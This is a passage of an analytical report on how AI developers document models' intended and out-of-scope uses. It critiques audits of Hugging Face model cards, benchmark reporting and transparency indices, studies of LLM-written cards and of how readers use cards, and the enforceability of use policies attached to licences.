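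### Five hundred cards read by people

For *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) had four people check the model cards of 500 popular sentiment models, which label text as positive, negative or neutral, for 39 items from Hugging Face's template. They found nothing about out-of-scope use in 99% of the cards, nothing about bias, risks or limitations in 96%, nothing about direct use in 85%, and nothing about training data in 68%.

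In the sentiment study, more popular models had fuller cards, with a rank correlation of 0.62 between downloads and the share of template items with full information. Chae and colleagues did not find this pattern in their 2026 audit. Both results can be right. The top 100 models in the sentiment study accounted for more than 99.99% of downloads, so most of the 500 had very few users, while all the models in the audit were widely used. Popularity may separate models with empty cards from the rest without predicting which widely used models have the best cards. The studies also used different measures, since the audit counted risk keywords rather than template items.

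Kadasi and colleagues also wanted to check the scores developers had published. About 60% of the models had no score to check, and almost none of the rest came with details of the test data, so the researchers used three standard collections instead: tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. About 88% of the models with a usable score did worse on these than their cards reported.

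The paper's evidence does not establish its conclusion that the developers overstated their models' performance. Suppose a card reports a score of 0.90 and the model gets 0.75 on tweets. The reported score is probably too high if the developer also tested on tweets, but it may be accurate if the developer tested on hotel reviews, in which case the drop is due to distribution shift. The cards left out details of the developers' tests, which would have fit on one line, so Kadasi and colleagues could not tell whether they were repeating those tests or trying the models on a different kind of text.

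The substitute test may also have been too easy for some models, because it included each collection's training data. At least 55 of the 500 models had been trained on one of these collections. On 1,000 newly collected Reddit comments, mostly about politics in Asian countries, the models scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.74 on the cards. Reddit comments are full of slang and sarcasm, and the people who labelled these agreed only moderately, so a perfect score was probably impossible.

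### Why the counts differ so much

Smaller audits found warnings in a much larger share of cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 varied Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in over 90% of them and out-of-scope uses in roughly 60%. The 60% figure is uncertain because the paper gives it as an example of categories that fell below 50%. *Learning From the Best* (2026) searched 18 popular cards for sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and found that 12 cards had at least one.

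| Audit | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, October 2022 | Software sorted sentences by topic | Unsuitable uses in 8.1% of filled-in use sections |
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment models, August 2024 | Four people read each card | Out-of-scope uses in about 1% of cards |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 varied cards, 2025 | Scoring on three levels of completeness | Out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% of cards |
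| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards, 2026 | Keyword search | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 67% of cards |

The last row has the loosest criterion, because a card could qualify by mentioning any one of four subjects. Averaging the four results would be meaningless. The 1% figure is probably the best guide for a buyer considering a small specialised model, while the higher figures are more relevant to a well-known model.

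*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) applied free software to 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The software turns a model's page into a machine-readable list of facts, such as its licence, datasets and limitations. On average, it filled in 19.5% of the model-card part of the list. It recorded a "primary purpose" for practically every model but a "domain" for only four. The software probably found the purpose in a standard label and had no such label for the domain, since it is unlikely that only four of nearly 98,000 model pages mentioned a field such as medicine or law. The 19.5% is therefore better evidence of what this software can extract than of what a person reading the pages would find.

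Close reading gives more detail but covers far fewer models. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read ten model cards, five praised in earlier studies and five for models trending in early 2025. All ten cards included some explanation of the data, training or results. Explanations of what makes a model more or less accurate were scarce, although the original model card format has a section for these factors.

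These figures are too early to show the effect of the EU's AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that most studies of Hugging Face documentation took place before the Act applied.

### Three measures from the Evaluation Cards corpus

Reuel and colleagues, who built the Evaluation Cards website, used its records to measure how developers and others report test results. In 2026 the collection covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and more than 100,000 results from 30 organisations. The three main findings are measures of quite different things, although they sound equally damning.

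*Completeness* is the share of a benchmark's 28 fields on the website that are filled in. These fields cover matters such as its goals, intended uses, scoring and known limitations. The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, or 3 fields out of 28. The score was always present, and the missing fields were mostly those that explain what it means.

The website takes most of its background information from automatically generated descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. For the other 424, a clear statement of limitations in the original paper would not have counted. The median benchmark is probably one of these, since they make up two-thirds of the total, so the low figure does not show that benchmark creators write almost nothing. The choice of fields also lowers the figure, because two of the 28 fields, a link to a plan registered in advance and a note on whether the benchmark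 is still in use, were empty for every benchmark.

*Reproducibility* is assessed for each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Of 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For ordinary tests, the website requires only two settings: the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers, and the maximum length of a reply. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, require a few more, and every agent test lacked the plan and limits for the run.

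Requiring both settings can exclude correct scores that lack a reported temperature, and can accept results that omit the language of the questions. Comparing developers with outsiders is more informative. Across 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both had published results, outsiders reported an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers reported none.

The third measure is how many parties reported a result for the same model on the same benchmark. For 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, only one party did, and it was often someone other than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on agent benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. When only one party reports a result, nobody can compare it with another party's. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the website's 5% threshold in 94 of 181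 cases.

The sources shape this figure as well. Much of the data comes from public leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, with more English benchmarks and large models than a balanced sample would contain. A second result in a company's PDF would not count until somebody added it. The collection is also very sparse, because 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks could form almost 3.7 million pairs:

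49,865 ÷ (5,816 × 635) = 1.4%

Many of the missing model-benchmark pairs would make no sense, such as a text-only model on a test with photographs. Still, a buyer who finds a suitable benchmark will often find no result on it for the model they are considering.

### How benchmark papers describe what they test

A developer who accurately cites a vague benchmark paper still passes on a vague claim. Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed this problem in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), for which 29 experts examined 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

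Most of the papers, 78.2%, defined what they meant to measure. But 47.8% of these definitions were of contested ideas such as harmlessness, for which researchers have no agreed meaning. The share of papers with a widely accepted definition was therefore

78.2% × 52.2% = 40.8%

A clear definition can be useful even if it is contested, because a buyer who disagrees with how a benchmark defines "harmless" can look for another test. A buyer who sees only the word "harmless" beside a score may not realise that its definition is open to dispute.

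Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that somebody needed. Another 28.5% used only artificial tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of people in an invented conversation. Most of the rest fell in between, such as exam questions or real shopping requests on a mock website.

Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their questions. More than half (55.2%) chose at least some questions to cover a defined range of tasks, which is often a good alternative. The review reports that 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get and another 27.0% did so in part, but elsewhere it gives 27.0% as the share that used any such data. The total could therefore be 27% or 39%.

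The paper's example of the harm this can do is a mathematics exam that bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do very well on these questions and then fail on the larger numbers in a company's accounts. A developer who reported the result as "mathematics" would hide this limit without misstating the score.

Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or gave a margin of error when comparing models. More of them (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the most useful kind of evidence for a buyer.

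These judgements are somewhat subjective. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out companies' private tests of their own products.

### The largest developers

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* grades companies on 100 kinds of disclosure. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) assessed 13 companies, each on one leading model chosen around May of that year. Scores averaged about 41 and ranged from 14 (Midjourney and xAI) to 95 (IBM). The table shows the disclosures most relevant to scope.

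| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | 13 |
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Abilities that it specifically trained for | 7 |
| Results of its own risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

None of the 100 items is called "intended use". The first row covers permission, but a use can be permitted without being intended or tested, as the Lisbon clinic found. The third row is closer to intended use. In earlier editions, a company could get credit for a description as broad as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it aimed for in post-training. That list covers what the model should be good at and need not mention users or settings.

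All 13 companies in the Index disclosed rules on use, but only 21.2% of the popular open-weight models had a card or licence that pointed to such rules. The Index counts a policy found anywhere in a company's public material, and most of the companies sell access to their models and want to protect themselves. A small developer who uploads a free model may have no lawyer and no website apart from the card.

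The companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, averaging 15% across five items that include the mix of languages and the mix of domains. Eight companies disclosed none of the five, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta got credit only for the amount of data. IBM disclosed all five, and Writer disclosed the amount and one other item. So at most two of the 13 companies had properly described which languages or domains their training data covered.

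Most of the Hugging Face cards from 2022 also didn't describe the data their models were trained on, even though developers filled in the training section more often than any other. Those sections were often about technical settings, and only 32.7% of them, or about 24% of all cards, described the data.

The average score in the Index fell from 58 in 2024, which Wan and colleagues describe as a decline in transparency. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. A company that doesn't submit a report can lose points for information it would otherwise have provided. Some companies did withdraw information they had previously published, which is better evidence of a real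 decline than the average score.

### Stated uses and tested uses

The audits fairly consistently found that developers disclose the conditions and limits of their tests less often than other information. Large companies publish scores without the prompts, and many small developers publish neither. None of the audits compared the uses a developer recommends with the uses it tested.

Existing counts of model cards that state an intended use and of cards that report a test are not enough to determine how many cards report a test of the intended use. If 60 out of 100 cards state an intended use and 60 report a test, anywhere from 20 to 60 cards could do both. Even a card that does both might recommend the model for customer support and report a score on law exams.

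To measure how well tests match recommended uses, researchers would have to list the uses on each card and look for a test with the same task, language and kind of user. They would need clear rules for partial matches, because the specialists who rated test items for Diddee and colleagues often disagreed about them. Some recommendations, such as "research and commercial use", are too vague to check. Counting them as matches would reward vagueness, so an audit should count them separately.

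An auditor could start by counting how many of a model's supported languages have their own score, because languages are easier to match to scores than uses are. For the post-trained Llama 4 models, the count would be one out of 12, because only English has its own score and the only multilingual score is an average.

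## Whether documentation changes what people do

Filling the gaps in published documentation takes developers' time and is only worthwhile if someone then acts differently. A few small studies have looked at the writers and readers of model cards, but there is hardly any evidence about what happens once a model is in use.

### Prompting authors as they write

Many data scientists build models in a notebook, a document that mixes code with notes. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) describes DocML, a tool that adds a model-card panel to the notebook. The tool briefly describes each section of the card, links to good examples, and warns users who export a card with empty sections. It also links parts of the card to the code they describe.

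Sixteen data scientists took part in the test, eight with the tool and eight without. They had about 20 minutes to choose between two models and complete the card for their choice, then another 20 to build a new model and update the card. The card they started with was incomplete, and the researchers had made it contradict the code in three places.

Three participants with the tool and none without it wrote about ethics, for example by noting that the model used race as an input. But if exactly three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a 10% chance that all three would be in the tool group. A technical fault also made the tool unavailable to one of the three until the end of the second task.

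The tool didn't help people find mistakes. Participants who had it fixed 9 of the 24 planted errors, and those without it fixed 10. It did help most of its users keep the notes in the notebook consistent with the card. As for scope, two participants with the tool described the problem their model was supposed to solve, but the only person the paper mentions editing the intended-use section worked without it.

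Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lab study cannot properly test the effect of reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. A better study would follow developers at work for several months. It could also count the extra tests they ran, which matter more to a buyer than an extra paragraph of documentation.

### Cards written by a language model

Another way to get fuller cards is to have a language model write them. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested this on 48 popular Hugging Face models that already had long cards. *MetaGAI* (2026) offers a benchmark for generated cards.

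Toma and colleagues first had a language model rearrange each existing card into the standard sections. They instructed it to add nothing and to write "Not available" where the card had no information. They then compared the results with the originals by hand, using a checklist of facts. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, and the worst kept 47.9%.

About 10% of the subsections contained invented or misread content. Ethical considerations and intended users were the worst affected, each with faults in 15 of the 48 cards. The program typically listed "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators" when the original mentioned only some of these groups or none.

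Next, the researchers removed the existing cards and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new ones from the other files in each model's folder and any research paper about the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked every section against its cited sources, and GPT-5 settled disagreements. This check found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three faulty sections in each of the other 22.

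The figure of 26 correct cards is a rough estimate, because nobody checked these verdicts by hand and one of the judges was the model that had written the cards. In the earlier rearranging test, human reviewers overruled a similar panel of models on 10 of the 38 sections it had flagged as containing misplaced text. The generated cards were also very similar in meaning to the originals, with an average score of 0.9 out of 1, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because "we tested the model in Portuguese" and "we did not test the model in Portuguese" would probably score as similar too.

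Some of the errors concerned scope. In one card, the program inferred a model's language specialisation from its name, llama-2-ko-7b. More worryingly, it gave an intended use for all 48 models. When the researchers had it generate new cards without the research papers for the 26 models that had one, 23 of the cards had no test results, but all 26 still gave an intended use.

A program can often work out from a configuration file that a model generates text, but not whom the developer intended it for, unless somebody wrote that down. If the program writes "intended for educators" anyway, a school will reasonably assume that the developer chose those words for a reason. An empty section would be better, because it would at least prompt the school to ask.

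People also fill in cards with text that gives little information about the model. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) found in *RiskRAG* that about 64,000 of the 450,000 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024 discussed risks, and 96% of these had copied the text from a much smaller set of cards. Their program drafts a model's risk report from the cards of similar models and from records of real incidents. These borrowed risks are useful suggestions for what to test, but they aren't findings about the new model. A sensible division of work would have the program collect settings and scores and the developer write the intended uses and tested conditions.

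### What 42 new cards did to downloads

The largest experiment on whether better cards affect people's behaviour is part of the 2022 study of Hugging Face. Liang and colleagues picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. For comparison, the researchers tracked 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

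They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change. To allow for general ups and downs on the site, the analysis subtracts the change among the comparison models:

effect = change with new cards − change without new cards

The researchers uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, with very different results. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch and by 2.4% for their comparison group, an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points. Downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval: 10.6% to 47.5%) for the 16 models in the second batch, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, without adjusting for changes in the comparison models.

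Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But the holiday, on 24 November, also fell within three weeks of the second upload, and it should have affected the comparison models too. The difference between the batches remains unexplained, and with so few models, a few unusual ones could have caused it. The study is some evidence that a good card can attract downloads, but it does not provide a reliable estimate of how many.

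Even a reliable figure would not show that people chose more suitable models. Suppose a model gets 1,000 downloads a week, 300 of them from people who need a different model. The table shows two ways a new card could raise downloads by 10%.

| | Suitable uses | Unsuitable uses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the card | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| The card helps people judge the model | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
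| The card just attracts attention | 700 | 400 | 1,100 |

A good out-of-scope note might reduce downloads, because people would read it and choose another model. To find out whether such notes change what people do, researchers would have to ask people what they wanted the model for and check later how well the model had worked.

### How readers use a card

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed 10 experts and then 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. The analysts first looked at an ordinary Hugging Face model card for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half of them could not correctly say what the model did, and three of those who could were not confident in their answers.

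The researchers then demonstrated an interactive card. It began with a plain summary, and readers could type in their own sentences, see results for different groups of people and get a warning when a group was too small for a reliable result. Of the 20 analysts, 18 found it easier to read and understand than the ordinary card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. They had all seen the ordinary card first, which probably helped them understand the interactive one. Much of the benefit came from the layout and simpler language, which any developer could copy without making the card interactive.

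Neither card helped much with unintended uses. One analyst asked, "how would I know what [is] unintended?" A list of specific untested conditions would be easier to act on. Another analyst described opening six or seven cards at once to rule out unsuitable models, and such a list would help with that. It would have to be short and near the top, since a third analyst expected to lose patience after 30 or 40 seconds.

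Rao and colleagues came closer to testing a real decision. They asked 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals to choose between two models for a job, such as describing photographs on a news website. Participants first chose based on short descriptions. They then read about a real failure in that kind of work, along with risk information about both models, and could change their choice. Everyone did this twice, once with the risk sections of the ordinary cards and once with the longer RiskRAG reports.

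Among developers, 82% changed their choice after reading the RiskRAG reports and 76% after reading the ordinary cards, a difference of about two people. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%. The story about the failure may have caused many of the changes in both conditions. No group read the story without the risk information, so the study can't separate their effects.

Developers and designers explained their choices better with the RiskRAG reports, according to reviewers who counted the risks and remedies each explanation mentioned. The RiskRAG reports were longer and gave them more risks and remedies to repeat, which makes the improvement less impressive. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading either kind of report. The drop was larger with RiskRAG, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lower confidence can be good if it leads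 to more testing. The experiment could not show whether anyone chose better, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of models with no right answer.

For Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 technical evaluators, engineers and policy specialists from nine organisations in early 2026. They asked which information was essential and which was merely helpful. Ten interviewees discussed the problem of a single score hiding the separate parts of a benchmark. Such interviews are useful for designing a card, but people may ask for information they would not use when choosing a model.

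There seems to be no similar experiment with hospital buyers or clinicians. This is one reason the US government and its critics could disagree so completely about whether anyone used the health model cards. A feasible study would give hospital committees the same sales material about several products, give half of the committees a one-page scope statement as well, and record which tests each committee asked for before buying.

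### How a description becomes a rule

A model card by itself only informs people. To limit what they do with the model, a developer can write an acceptable use policy and make it part of the licence, so that anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Meta does this with Llama, as Chae and colleagues describe.

In the audit by Chae and colleagues, however, 61.4% of the 500 popular open-weight models had a permissive open-source licence, most often Apache 2.0. That licence grants everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work, and none of its conditions for sharing concern what the work is used for. This is deliberate, since the Open Source Initiative approves such licences only if they do not exclude any field of activity.

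A developer that releases a model under Apache 2.0 and then posts a policy on its website forbidding use for surveillance is trying to restrict what the licence permits. Alibaba has created this conflict with most of its Qwen models. Chae and colleagues argue that the licence often overrides the policy in such cases. They propose a modified Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached, though the result would no longer be an open-source licence in the usual sense.

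Even a well-written restriction may not be enforceable. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless users had proper notice of them. Open-source licences rely mainly on copyright, which requires a human author. It is unclear whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, qualify. If they don't, a developer would have to rely more on contract law, and someone who got the model from a third party may never have agreed to a contract.

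The practical obstacles are greater still. A company that runs a model on its own servers can look for forbidden requests and close the accounts that send them. Once the weights are public, people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot see how they use it or take the copy back. They can also modify the model and publish it again without the original card. Chae and colleagues suggest making people acknowledge the rules before downloading, and having websites such as Hugging Face remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures might deter careless users, but determined ones could get a copy elsewhere. The paper leaves open how to measure whether such rules reduce misuse.

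Another objection is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform the people they are for. Chae and colleagues answer that the readers of model cards are more sophisticated than ordinary consumers. This is true of many developers, but the analysts Crisan and colleagues interviewed struggled with an ordinary model card even though they worked with data for a living.

### Forbidden, untested and unsuitable uses

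Developers often put very different things under "out-of-scope uses". A reader needs to know which is meant, because each calls for a different response.

| Status of the use | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Writing fraudulent emails, however well the model does it | Different terms from the developer, though not for a crime |
| Untested | Advising patients in Portuguese | A test |
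| Tested, with poor results | Reading handwritten prescriptions, if the model got a third of them wrong | A better model or a different product design |

If a card reads only "not for medical use", the Lisbon clinic cannot tell which row of the table applies. Adding "because we have not tested it" would make that clear.

### Whether a warning just shifts the blame

Critics of such notes can argue that they mostly protect developers. A developer can easily write "not for medical advice", still sell the model to companies that build health products, and point to the note if a patient is harmed. The AI Act's exception for suppliers that exclude high-risk uses gives developers another incentive to write these notes.

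One analyst interviewed by Crisan and colleagues thought that users, not whoever provided the model, were responsible for knowing what they were doing. An expert they interviewed said that people increasingly see vague statements about bias as a "cop-out", since whoever writes them admits a problem without saying what it is.

But a note also gives buyers grounds to demand evidence. If the card shows that nobody tested the model in Portuguese, the clinic can ask the seller for a Portuguese test, make payment depend on the result, or buy something else. An employee with doubts can show the card to a manager. One analyst in the same study said the interactive card "gives you the basis to have that conversation" about safety. If the clinic ignores the note, an injured patient can use it to show that the clinic knew about the gap.

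Whether this reply is convincing depends on how the note is worded and who reads it. A blanket exclusion gives the clinic nothing specific to ask for, so it does little except shift the blame. A list of specific untested conditions is much more useful, at least to a buyer that can arrange the missing tests. A small clinic would be better off if the developer ran those tests once for all its customers. The patient using the chatbot will probably never see the card and depends on the clinic to have read it.
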